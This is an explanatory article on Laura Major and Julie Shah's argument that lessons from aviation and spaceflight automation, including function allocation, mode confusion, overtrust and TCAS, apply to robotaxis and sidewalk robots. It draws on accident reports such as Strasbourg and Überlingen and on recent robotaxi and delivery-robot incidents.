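# Laura Major and Julie Shah on what aviation and spaceflight automation can teach designers of everyday robots

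## The argument from aerospace to everyday robots

A working robot is a machine, such as a robotaxi or a sidewalk delivery robot, that acts largely on its own in spaces it shares with people. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, and Julie Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argue that designers of these machines can learn from aircraft and spacecraft, where people have shared control with computers for decades. Both trained in human factors, the study of how people perceive, decide and err when using machines, and how to design machines accordingly. They made their case in a book for general readers, *What To Expect When You're Expecting Robots* (2020), and in related interviews.

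### Two careers and a book

As a student, Major liked both engineering and psychology but thought they were unrelated. Then, while she was touring Georgia Tech, someone pointed out the building where engineering psychologists worked out how to design a cockpit. She told the story in the MINDWORKS podcast episode *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors* [sic]. Her MIT master's thesis, *Human-centered systems analysis of mixed equipage in ocean air traffic control*, is about ocean airspace in which some aircraft carry newer equipment than others. She went on to Draper Laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where she designed decision aids for astronauts and military personnel and came to lead a division. She then developed drones at CyPhy Works (later Aria Insights) before moving to self-driving cars. She became Motional's chief technology officer when the company started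 in 2020, and Motional (2025) announced in June 2025 that its board had confirmed her as chief executive.

Shah's work moved from machines towards the people who use them. She studied aerospace engineering at MIT, where she was first drawn to control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots. Her master's research was in human factors and her doctorate in artificial intelligence, on planning and scheduling. Before joining the MIT faculty, she worked on manufacturing robots at Boeing, according to *Julie Shah*, a short biography from the Computing Research Association. Her laboratory now develops robots that work beside people on assembly lines, and software that supports the decisions of nurses, doctors and fighter pilots.

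The book grew out of a conference talk of about 15 minutes, in which Major discussed early commercial robots and what industrial experience could offer them. Shah was in the audience, and had been covering many of the same themes each year in an MIT course on human supervisory control, in which a person oversees a machine that does the moment-to-moment work. Each was already thinking about a book but felt too busy to write one, so they agreed over lunch to write it together. The date of that first meeting is slightly uncertain. *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, an October 2020 MIT News article, places it about a year earlier, but Major remembers that she still worked at Draper, which would make it earlier than that.

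Major and Shah write in their book that robots will work with us and no longer for us. A factory arm or a robot vacuum cleaner works for us as a tool, carrying out a narrow task in surroundings that people have arranged for it. A robot that works with us has to get along in places that nobody has prepared. MIT News gives the example of a delivery robot that meets a person who is pushing a stroller and balancing a cup of coffee. A human passerby would probably step aside, but a robot that treats the person as just another obstacle would not. Shah says that the book puts equal emphasis on designing better robots and on changing their surroundings, from crosswalks to social norms.

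### The argument in four premises

According to the *Publishers Weekly* review of the book (2020), Major and Shah build their argument on early automation in aviation and the space program. The following account of how they extend it to everyday robots is pieced together from their interviews.

1. Aviation became safe because engineers learned to design the person and the machine as one system. Shah said in an interview with Computer Vision News (2021) that this is one of the reasons why the United States has such a safe air transportation system. The alternative, which she rejects, is to engineer the technology as if it were independent of what people can do.

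2. Working robots raise the same kinds of problem. None of them really functions independently, Shah says, and people misjudge them much as pilots have misjudged cockpit automation. A driver may believe that the car is in one mode when it is in another (mode confusion), or rely on it more than its abilities justify (overtrust).

3. The remedies carry over if designers adapt them. Shah told Computer Vision News that lessons from aviation can translate into safer systems across society, though robots in public also need social norms and policies that develop alongside them. Major expects some innovations from air transport to speed up the deployment and improvement of robots on the ground.

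4. Designers should therefore build the remedies in from the start rather than wait for accidents. In Publishers Weekly's *Things to Come* (2020), an interview with both authors, Shah said that with robots "we need to be thinking about unintended consequences right from the beginning". On MINDWORKS she named as a particular worry the questions that nobody asks while a technology is still at the design stage.

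### Who does what in a Moon landing

Designing a person and a machine as one system means deciding which tasks each does and who can overrule whom. Engineers call this function allocation. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory had to make these decisions for the Apollo guidance system in the 1960s. David Hoag, the technical director of that work, described the design in *Apollo Guidance and Navigation* as a compromise between complete automation and extreme dependence on the astronaut.

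The compromise left the astronaut with a lot to do. In *Man/Machine Allocation in the Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control System*, Nevins, Johnson and Sheridan (1968) studied the rendezvous in lunar orbit, when one person flew the command module alone, and identified about 70 crew functions. Roughly half were setting up and sequencing equipment, including backups, and these took up a provisionally estimated 25 to 40 percent of the crew's workload.

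One navigation task shows how finely work could be divided between astronaut and computer. The command module's computer estimated the other spacecraft's position and corrected the estimate with sightings through an optical instrument. When a correction exceeded a preset threshold, the computer displayed it before applying it. The astronaut then checked that he was tracking the spacecraft and not a star, and decided whether to accept the correction. At the time of the paper, the engineers had set the threshold to zero, so the astronaut reviewed every correction. Nevins and colleagues acknowledged that designers were giving people such jobs to fill technological gaps. They asked how many more functions a cockpit could take before chaos resulted, and hoped that better computers would free the crew to supervise.

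Don Eyles, who worked on the lander's software, gives a timed account of the landing in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004). Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin began Apollo 11's powered descent on July 20, 1969, from about 50,000 feet (15 km). The crew selected the braking program on a keypad. The computer calculated when to fire the engine and which way the craft should point, then turned it in that direction. Five seconds before ignition, the display flashed for the crew's approval, and Aldrin pressed PROCEED.

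For about the next eight minutes, the computer steered and throttled the engine to slow the lander. Only one step required people, which was accepting the landing radar's altitude data. The computer's altitude estimate differed from the radar's by about 2,900 feet. The software checked whether the radar data were plausible, but it could not use them until the crew and Mission Control had both agreed. Houston approved the difference, and Aldrin keyed in the command.

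In the middle of this an alarm went off, code 1202. The computer had more work than it could finish in time, because a fault in the interface with a different radar was using about 13 percent of its processing time. Aldrin called up the code and Armstrong asked Houston for a reading. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer, had to decide whether to continue or abort. He had recently taken part in a review that rated 1202 as safe to fly through unless it came too often or the craft strayed off course. Two specialists in a back room supported him, and he said go half a minute after the alarm.

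At 7,400 feet (2.3 km) the craft pitched forward and the ground ahead came into view. The computer displayed an angle, and Armstrong could sight along a scale on his window at that angle to see where an automatic landing would put them. He could also have shifted the spot with a hand controller. But three more alarms came within 40 seconds, and Armstrong later said they kept most of the crew's attention inside the cockpit when they would normally have been evaluating the site. He still noticed that they were heading for the near side of a large crater surrounded by rocks. At 650 feet (200 m) he switched the autopilot out of its automatic mode and took control of the craft's attitude with a joystick. At 430 feet (130 m) he entered another mode, in which each flick of a switch changed the rate of descent by one foot per second and the computer adjusted the engine to match. He flew over the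 rocks and touched down about twelve and a half minutes after ignition.

Armstrong's landing was only partly manual. He chose the site and tilted the craft, while the computer ran the engine throughout and the autopilot held the attitude steady whenever he released the joystick. The division of work did not go entirely as planned, because trouble with the computer took away much of the attention Armstrong needed to judge the site, which was his job.

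### Draper's autonomous flight manager

The Instrumentation Laboratory became Draper Laboratory, where Major faced the same question a generation later. One of her first projects was an autonomous flight manager, software to help a crew return to the Moon. She told MINDWORKS she was surprised to find an Apollo-era paper that already debated how to divide control between the guidance computer and the astronauts. She thought Larry Young of MIT had co-written it. The paper by Nevins and colleagues fits her description, but Young was not a co-author, so she may have meant a different paper.

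*Conceptual Human-System Interface Design for a Lunar Access Vehicle* (2005), a report from MIT's Humans and Automation Laboratory, argued that 35 years of technical advances called for a fresh look at the roles of the human and the automation in a lunar lander. Kessler and Forest's *Human-Interactive Autonomous Flight Manager for Precision Lunar Landing* describes how Draper proposed to divide those roles. The flight manager would handle low-level control of the vehicle and signal when it needed a decision. The astronauts would supervise, and they or a remote operator could interrupt and redirect the flight manager at several levels.

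Major's work on the project included working out how a crew would use the flight manager during the descent. Chua and Major (2009), in *Task Modeling for Lunar Landing Redesignation*, studied the choice of a new landing point, a decision Armstrong had to make in a hurry. In their version, a laser scanner maps the hazards once the site comes into view. The flight manager then proposes up to five alternative points, weighing safety, fuel and closeness to places of interest. The crew can change those weights with sliders to get new proposals, and they make the final choice.

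The question was how long the crew would need. Chua and Major broke the task into tiny actions and gave each a standard time: 1.2 seconds to perceive or think about something, 0.62 to choose, 1.15 to reach for a button and 0.2 to press it. The display showed details for only two alternatives at once, next to the default site. Examining one such pair takes two reaches, two presses, fourteen acts of perception and two choices:

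2 × (1.15 + 0.2) + 14 × 1.2 + 2 × 0.62 = 20.74 seconds

Five alternatives make ten pairs, so a crew that compared every pair would spend almost three and a half minutes on comparison alone. Across 480 scenarios, the estimated time for the whole task ranged from about 25 seconds to about 5 minutes, while Apollo crews had 120 seconds or less.

These are estimates from a model, not timings of astronauts. The standard times come from research on people at ordinary computers, with the reach for a cockpit button treated as a mouse movement, and the worst case assumes a crew that insists on checking every pair. Each additional site that the machine proposed could add about a minute to that worst case, so a more capable machine could lengthen the person's task. Chua and Major recommended a decision aid that compares sites faster and a better way for the crew to tell the flight manager what they want,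 rather than concluding that the astronauts should give up the decision. They also suggested that training could limit how often a crew changes its priorities.

### The puzzle piece

Shah told MINDWORKS that an engineer can make an aircraft capable of flying itself, but it is never truly independent, and the automation has to fit the pilot "like a puzzle piece". Designers have to work around what a person can do, because someone must be able to monitor the machine, coach it through steps and catch it when something isn't going right. People and machines also make different errors, and Shah told Computer Vision News that they can cover each other's gaps if designers combine them well. Combining them can also make new machines possible, such as some fuel-efficient aircraft that are too unstable for any pilot to fly without a computer.

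Shah's example of a poor fit comes from car factories. A mobile robot, safe enough to work without a cage, is moving along the line when a worker steps out of position to talk to someone. The robot stops and waits for the space to clear. If the wait lasts ten seconds, the whole line may have to stop. The robot models the person only as an obstacle, so it cannot anticipate where the worker will go next, even though the division of tasks is sound. Shah says beeping doesn't necessarily help, because people may not move unless they understand what happens if they stay put.

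Major also takes up the puzzle piece, and thinks dividing control has become harder since Apollo because machines can do more. That seems right, since the astronaut got any job a computer plainly could not do, with little debate. Now that there are fewer such jobs, designers have to decide what the machine should do as well as what it can do. In Major's business, they also have to fit the machine to more people than a trained crew. A robotaxi carries passengers who may want to know why it came so close to a truck, sometimes needs help from a remote operator, and drives past bystanders who know nothing about how it works.

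## How people misread automation: mode confusion, surprise and overtrust

A robotaxi passenger, like a pilot using an autopilot, has what human factors researchers call a mental model: an idea of what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Nobody's mental model of a complicated machine is complete, and usually it doesn't need to be. Problems arise when the model is wrong about something that matters. Aviation researchers have studied three of these problems for decades: mode confusion, surprise and overtrust.

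A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system interprets inputs and behaves. Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the system is in. Automation surprise happens when the system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user did expect. Overtrust is relying too much on the system.

A car with automatic steering can produce mode confusion, surprise and overtrust. A driver who thinks the steering is on when it has switched itself off is experiencing mode confusion, and the surprise comes when the car drifts out of its lane. Another driver may know that the steering is on but overtrust it, looking down at a phone on a road the system cannot handle. A clearer display would help the first driver but might do little for the second.

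### Thirty-three at Strasbourg

On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain at night while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) is more cautious than the common description of the crash as a case of mode confusion.

To start a descent, an A320 pilot turned a knob until the right number appeared in a small window. A separate button switched the knob and window between two modes. In one mode the number was the descent angle in degrees, and in the other it was the vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary of the accident, "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute.

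The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. How fast an aircraft loses height at a given angle depends on its speed over the ground:

descent rate = ground speed × tan(angle)

The aircraft was flying at about 185 knots, and one knot is about 101.3 feet per minute. Ignoring the wind, the planned angle would have given

185 × 101.3 × tan 3.3° ≈ 1,080 feet per minute

The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet (1,000 m) per minute, about three times as fast. The Commission calls the descent four times too fast because it compares this with a planned rate of about 800 feet per minute. But that planned rate assumes the normal approach speed, about 137 knots by the same formula, and the crew had not yet slowed to that speed.

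The Commission could not establish with certainty why this happened, but rated two explanations "quite probable". In the first, mode confusion, the crew believed they had selected the angle mode, but had either forgotten to switch or pressed an identical button, close to the knob, that changed the altitude display to metres. In the second, the captain knew he was in vertical speed mode and meant to stay there, but mechanically dialled in 33 because he remembered the number from his briefing. The Commission considered a fault in the control panel very improbable but could not rule it out. The FAA summary calls the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

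The panel's layout made either mistake easier. The mode button was in the middle of the panel, some way from the knob, so a hurried pilot could set a number and start the descent in one movement without touching the button. The digits were about three times as large as the letters that identified the mode. The Commission thought that a pilot who had mixed up 33 and 3.3 would hardly ever notice the mistake by looking at the number again.

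The crew then had just under a minute to notice. They were busy lining up with the runway after a late change of plan, and nearly everything they said was about their sideways position. The vertical speed indicator had reached the end of its scale and turned amber. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain saw that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, but he apparently did not ask why it was speeding up. The Commission explained that people easily notice a signal that fits their mental model and appears where their attention already is, but a signal that contradicts the model has to be much stronger. A ground proximity warning system might have provided a stronger signal, but the aircraft didn't have one. Other crews had ignored such warnings because they did not fit their understanding of the situation.

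Trust was involved too. The captain had only 162 hours on the A320 and was wary of it, but the Commission thought he probably had almost total confidence that the autopilot would do what he asked. If either of the likelier explanations is right, that confidence was justified, because the autopilot flew exactly what he had set, which was not what he thought he had set.

Other crews had made similar errors. From reported incidents, the Commission estimated that mode errors of this kind went unnoticed for some time about once every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, so that rate would mean about 14 cases, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Later displays add two zeros, so the same vertical speed appears as "-3300". Designers of working robots can copy this by making settings with different meanings look different at a glance, especially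 to someone who is distracted.

### When the automation hands control back

Unlike the Strasbourg crew, who apparently never discovered that anything was wrong, the pilots of Air France 447 knew at once. On June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

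The sudden handover is better described as an automation surprise than as mode confusion. The pilots knew that the autopilot was off, and one of them read out the new mode of the flight controls. The pilot flying may still have counted on protection that the aircraft no longer had, which would be a kind of mode confusion, but nobody can know what he believed. After the handover, the crew failed to work out that they had stalled.

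Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between new information and what a person expected, while startle is a more bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow, harmless change can surprise a pilot without startling them, and a loud noise can startle someone who knew it was coming. In Landman's study, pilots had more difficulty managing a stall when it was unexpected. This is a problem for any design that treats the person as a backup, because the automation disengages when conditions are unusual and the person has to take over while still working out what has happened.

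Most surprises are much milder. In *Automation surprise*, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that each experienced about three a year on average, rarely with serious consequences. The aircraft ended up in a state the crew did not want in fewer than 10 percent of the cases they reviewed. If those cases were typical, a pilot would experience a surprise that serious less than once every three years.

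These numbers are reassuring about aviation, but they depend on what pilots noticed and remembered, so they leave out mode errors that nobody detected. The low rate of serious consequences is also partly due to the setting. An airliner at cruising altitude usually has enough room and time for two trained people to sort out a problem, while a driver whose car stops steering in the middle of a bend may have a second or two. The same number of surprises could therefore do more harm on the road, and there are far more drivers than pilots.

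### Robots that change under their users

An A320 pilot could at least expect the panel to work the same way from day to day, but a robot that learns while in use may change. Major told MINDWORKS that developers have to design such learning very carefully, partly because most robots can hurt people. Any big change therefore needs rigorous testing before release, and a robot that keeps changing itself can change in ways that haven't been tested. She also raised the problem of mental models, saying that if a system is "changing underneath" its users, their ability to work with it can suffer.

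The second problem can arise even when every change is an improvement. Suppose a delivery robot has always waited for people to pass in a narrow corridor, and the staff have learned to walk straight on. After an update, it starts to edge past them instead. The robot may be more efficient, and safe by its developers' measurements, but the staff still expect it to wait.

Shah leans somewhat the other way. In the same conversation, she said laboratory studies have shown that teams do worse when designers fix all the rules for how a robot works with a person in advance, and better when the robot can gather data and update its model of that person. People differ, and no designer can write down everything they will do. She also acknowledged that machine learning makes it harder to test robots and ensure they are safe.

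The two positions are compatible only if designers are selective about what changes. A robot could learn that one worker reaches for parts with the left hand and adjust its timing, without changing what its signals mean or when it gives way. Designers could make larger changes in tested releases and tell users what is different. Limiting changes this way would lose some of the benefit of learning, and it is hard to say how much without trying it on a particular job.

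Users can also customize a machine. BMW's iDrive, introduced in 2001, put many of a car's functions behind a single rotary knob, so the effect of turning it depended on which menu was on the screen, as with the Strasbourg knob but with lower stakes. Howard (2006), in *Mid-Course Correction for BMWs iDrive*, wrote that BMW had heard complaints from owners for five years, and that its new X5 would have a row of eight programmable keys. A programmable key is quick for the person who set it up, but someone who borrows the car can't guess what it does. Customization suits a machine with one regular user better than one that a family or warehouse shares.

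### Robots that are too good

Major and Shah's book has a chapter titled "When Robots Are Too Good". Major explained to Publishers Weekly that a robot may do its job so well that people start to rely on it too much, or use it in ways its designers never intended. Shah's example was satellite navigation in cars. As it worked better overall, drivers found it easier to follow the directions when they shouldn't, and some who had stopped paying attention to their surroundings drove into lakes and rivers. She said this happens less often now, after about ten years of adjustment.

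Good performance can have this effect because users rarely see a mistake. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips, and a person takes two trips a day. On average, that person will wait 500 days to see the first mistake, and until then their experience will teach them that watching the robot is a waste of effort. Users of a less reliable robot that failed every week would keep watching it.

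The Commission of Investigation pointed out that nobody can operate a system in real time without some confidence in it, because confidence lets a person look away between checks. Someone with too much confidence checks too seldom and misses what is going on, while someone with too little checks constantly and runs out of attention for other things. Telling people to trust machines less is therefore not a complete answer. Designers want people's reliance to rise and fall with what the machine can do at that moment, which a long run of successes does not reliably show.

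Shah told MINDWORKS that people tend to trust a physical robot, especially a humanlike one, more than its abilities warrant. Making a robot look socially capable may therefore weaken the team it is supposed to help. But humanlike behavior does not always increase trust. In a study Shah described, a robot either stared straight ahead or turned its head camera to follow people as they walked by. When the camera followed them, people took a long, strange detour around the robot. That detour would be expensive on a car assembly line, where she says half a second can decide whether a robot is worth buying. Both examples support her more general point that designers need to know how a humanlike feature affects people before they add it.

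Shah illustrates overtrust with an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot guided people through a building during a simulated fire. Half of them had just seen it malfunction. By her account, even these people followed it wherever it went, including to a dark closet that clearly had no exit.

The original paper, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* by Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016), supports the main point but not every detail. Each participant first followed the robot to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly on the way. Then smoke filled the hallway and an alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions, although they could have left the way they had come in. The dark room comes from a small exploratory follow-up, in which most people still did not take the familiar way out.

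The robot's previous failure made no difference, which is remarkable, but one staged emergency with 26 people cannot establish how often this would happen in real fires. Some participants may have guessed that a university would not put them in danger. Others may have assumed that a robot placed there to guide people had information about the building that they lacked. Everyone followed the same robot, so the experiment also cannot show whether people would trust a humanlike one more.

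For everyday robots, the closest evidence comes from cars that steer and control their speed but need a driver to supervise. Shah gives Teslas as an example of cars whose drivers have to understand when to take over. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization funded by insurers, published a survey of regular users of three such systems. Fifty-three percent of General Motors Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their vehicle as fully self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Survey answers are not the same as behavior on the road, and different cars attract different buyers. Still, the large gap between the systems suggests that design or marketing may affect overtrust.

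### Would better training be enough?

Someone could accept all this and still argue that pilots and drivers misread automation because they do not understand it well enough, so they need better training rather than different machines.

The two pilots in the Strasbourg crash had 223 hours on the A320 between them, and the Commission thought it took about a year of active flying to understand an aircraft of that generation properly. It recommended more practice in the type of approach the crew had flown, and training in how crew members work together. Three months after the crash, Air Inter stopped pairing two novices on the A320, generally defined as pilots with fewer than 300 hours on the aircraft.

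The Commission still did not think training would be enough. In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface*, it acknowledged the crew's poor cross-checking but warned that cross-checking could be disrupted again "whatever the level of training may be". So it also asked for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected value to appear on the main flight display, where pilots were supposed to check their settings.

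Later research gives some support to this. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compared two accounts of why surprises happen. The first attributes them to the individual pilot's thinking, judged against how a pilot ought to think. The second treats understanding as something that people and equipment produce together as the crew try to make sense of what they see. The field data fitted the second account well. If that account is right, telling people to be more attentive addresses only part of the problem, because what the equipment shows is also part of the cause. Training may still help, and the survey data did not compare one remedy with another.

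The case for relying on training is much weaker outside aviation. Airline pilots have to qualify on each type of aircraft, and they fly with a colleague whose job includes catching their mistakes. A car buyer may get a short demonstration and a manual. A robotaxi passenger gets less, and a pedestrian gets nothing. Air Inter could refuse to pair two novices in a cockpit, but a carmaker can't stop a new owner from driving home alone. Even in factories, where people do receive training, Shah told MINDWORKS that when a robot has hurt someone, it is not enough to fix the training or add another asterisk to the manual.

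If most users will never be trained, designers need to find out what untrained people do. The Commission saw a weakness in how regulators had evaluated the A320's cockpit. The regulators relied largely on the first impressions of test pilots and officials, who knew more about the aircraft than ordinary crews and made different mistakes. Some errors appeared only later, while airline pilots were getting used to the aircraft. A robot company that tests mainly with its own engineers will have the same problem, and so will one that tests with members of the public for only an afternoon, since overtrust in particular may take months of good service to develop.

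## Coordinating robots with each other and with the public

Research on cockpits can still help designers of cars that have no driver. As Major pointed out on MINDWORKS, riders, remote operators and bystanders all still have to understand the car. Remote operators, who advise or direct a robot from elsewhere when it cannot resolve a situation alone, have to make sense of a scene they did not see develop. Bystanders, Major and Shah's word for people who have to deal with a robot without having chosen it, don't know where the car is going or what its blind spots are. From some angles, they can't tell whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

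Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who runs a robotics center at George Mason University, rejects the premise of the objection. She said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that no car is truly self-driving, because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. Companies dispute that description, but they do employ remote operators, who can misread a machine just as pilots can.

### Signals people already understand

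In its expressive robotics project, Motional looks for ways a car can signal to people what it is about to do. Major said that much of the research involves flashing lights or displays, which people have to learn to interpret. Motional wanted to use cues that people already rely on. Some of its studies found that pedestrians often use the way a car slows down to judge whether it will stop, so the car could brake a little earlier and more abruptly than it needs to. People also listen for the screech of brakes, and the company was working on amplifying that sound.

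Major gave no figures for how well this works. People need no training to use the approach, and an audible cue could help someone who cannot see the car. But braking is ambiguous, because a car that slows near a crosswalk may be giving way to the person at the curb or may be about to turn. Exaggerated braking also makes the ride somewhat slower and less comfortable, and a street full of amplified screeching would be unpleasant to live on.

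Signals may not be enough if the robot behaves strangely. Early in her career, Major talked with military pilots who had flown near early drones such as the Predator. The pilots said they kept well away because the drones behaved so differently from piloted aircraft. Pedestrians on a narrow sidewalk often don't have the room to do this, and Major thinks designers may have to change how a robot makes decisions so that people can predict what it will do.

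### From the Grand Canyon to TCAS

Aircraft also have to be predictable to each other. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other traffic. Major tells the story as two aircraft entering the same cloud, but the investigators concluded only that the pilots had not seen each other in time. They listed clouds as one possible reason, along with the limited view from the cockpits and a shortage of air traffic facilities and staff.

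The accident helped persuade Congress to pass the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MIT News wrongly gives the date as 1965. Major said the collision also led to major investment in ground equipment that could track aircraft and predict where their paths would cross, and to the "highways in the sky" that aircraft follow.

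Controllers can make mistakes too, so airliners also carry the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works without help from the ground. US airlines began to install it around 1990, and by the end of 1993 the FAA required it on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats.

1. TCAS sends out radio queries, and the transponders on nearby aircraft answer automatically. The delay before an answer arrives gives the other aircraft's distance, and the answer usually includes its altitude.

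2. TCAS repeats the measurement about once a second to find how fast the two aircraft are closing. It then estimates how soon they will meet:

   time = distance ÷ closing speed

3. If the time is short, TCAS gives a traffic alert so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. Above 20,000 feet (6,100 m), it does this about 48 seconds before the closest approach.

4. If the aircraft keep converging, TCAS gives an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. At the same altitudes, this comes about 35 seconds before the closest approach.

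5. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If both units choose the same direction, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses decides which one switches.

Two airliners flying toward each other at 450 knots have a closing speed of 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. The traffic alert would come when they were about 12 nautical miles (22 km) apart, and the instruction when they were just under 9 (16 km) apart. The pilots normally fly the maneuver themselves. TCAS never issues instructions to turn, because it can't measure the other aircraft's direction precisely enough.

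### Transponders, lanes and batons

Major and Shah propose a universal sensor that would let robots from any manufacturer detect and communicate with each other, whatever software they run, according to MIT News. A delivery robot could then avoid a block that was already full of robots. On MINDWORKS, Major imagined robots negotiating which one goes first at an intersection, or when it is safe to use a crosswalk. She thinks they will need this ability to operate safely in large numbers.

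Their other proposals would change the robots' surroundings. Cities could give robots their own lanes, like bike lanes. Shah also suggested transponders for people, such as a baton that a crossing guard could use to make every robot nearby pause while children cross.

The book calls the general idea behind such changes societal entropy. According to a review by AI and Faith, a group that studies AI from religious perspectives, a place has higher entropy when a robot is more likely to meet unexpected situations there, and robots in such places need more information about social norms. On a clear road, a car may need little information beyond the speed limit. If a branch has fallen across the road, the car also has to predict what other drivers will do and whether a child might walk out to pick up the branch. Organizing places to lower their entropy could reduce the number of judgments robots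 have to make that they make badly.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had trouble with judgments of this kind in November 2026. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo car tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the hard part was always going to be that driving is a social behavior as well as a matter of following rules.

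A baton that sends a coded radio signal would help, since a robot can recognize the signal more reliably than a wave of the hand. But police officers, construction workers and passersby after a crash often have to direct traffic at short notice, so robots would still have to understand people without batons. Cities would also need to keep thieves and pranksters from using batons to stop traffic.

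### When two layers disagree

Adding a layer of protection can create a new kind of accident if nobody has decided which layer takes priority. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet (11,000 m) near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his display. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

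Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending as the controller had ordered. The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions, so he repeated his order. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

Either set of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The rules at the time were not clear enough about which one pilots should obey. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, which makes sense because TCAS has fresher information and coordinates both aircraft.

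A robot at an intersection could face more conflicting signals than the Tupolev's crew did. The light may be green while an officer holds up a hand, and another robot may have just agreed to let it go first. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer's detour leads onto a highway that the car may not use. Major and Shah's proposals would add more signals, so designers and regulators would have to agree on which ones take priority for all manufacturers' robots. Requiring robots to stop whenever any signal means stop would prevent many collisions, but it would also leave robots standing where they shouldn't be.

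### How sidewalks differ from airspace

*We made flying nearly collision-proof decades ago*, an opinion piece in Fast Company, argues that the lesson from aerospace is mandatory communication. It says that aircraft have to share their positions, while more than 280 million registered vehicles use US roads with little communication between them. This slightly overstates the rule for aircraft, since some small ones can legally fly without a transponder away from busy airspace. But TCAS does depend on communication, because it cannot detect an aircraft that has no transponder.

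Almost no one on a sidewalk carries a transponder, and a city could hardly require it. Even if most people carried phones that broadcast their location, a robot that relied on those signals would be dangerous to a toddler or to anyone whose battery had run out. Robots therefore need to detect people with their own sensors. A common transponder would mainly help robots deal with each other, which is useful but a much smaller part of the problem than it is in the air.

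An airliner cannot stop in midair, so TCAS has to guide it past other aircraft. A delivery robot can stop almost at once. Stopping can still endanger some people, though the robot's designers may treat it as the safe choice. The AI and Faith review suggests that Major and Shah could have drawn more of their cases from disability, and mentions a Starship robot that left a wheelchair user stranded in a Pittsburgh street. The robot had stopped on the curb ramp she needed to get out of the road. It hit nobody, and a transponder would not have helped unless she had been carrying one too.

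This is a serious gap in an argument about designing for the people around a robot. People on foot can step over a curb or squeeze past a robot, so a robot that tests well with them may still trap someone who can't do either. Dedicated lanes could help by keeping robots off the sidewalk, but the lanes would have to cross curb ramps somewhere, and a lane taken from an existing sidewalk would leave less room for wheelchairs.

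San Francisco limited the robots instead. MIT News reports that in 2017 delivery robots were congesting the city's sidewalks and had become a hazard to older people with disabilities. That December, the Board of Supervisors allowed only testing, with no more than three robots per company and nine citywide, and required a person to stay close to each one. MIT News says the limits improved safety but may have held back innovation. Limits like these give designers time by reducing the number of bad encounters, but they don't solve the problem because the encounters themselves are no better.

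Other cities have allowed far larger numbers. Serve Robotics, one of several operators, had deployed more than 2,000 sidewalk robots in the US by December 2025. In September 2025, a widely shared video from West Hollywood showed one of its robots cutting in front of a man on a mobility scooter and then stopping. In Chicago, residents petitioned the city to suspend its robot trial until it released data on safety and accessibility. A video and a petition don't establish how common such encounters are, but they suggest that the problem in Pittsburgh persisted six years later.

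### How remote operators help

When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator is supposed to get it moving again. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can only give information or advice, which the truck follows only if it can do so safely.

Motional's letter, signed by its policy director, describes the process in more detail. A car that meets unusual traffic controls while picking someone up stops and sends the operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again before moving. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of these interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026, a drop Motional attributes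 to better driving software. These are shares of all interactions, so they do not show how often a car needs help.

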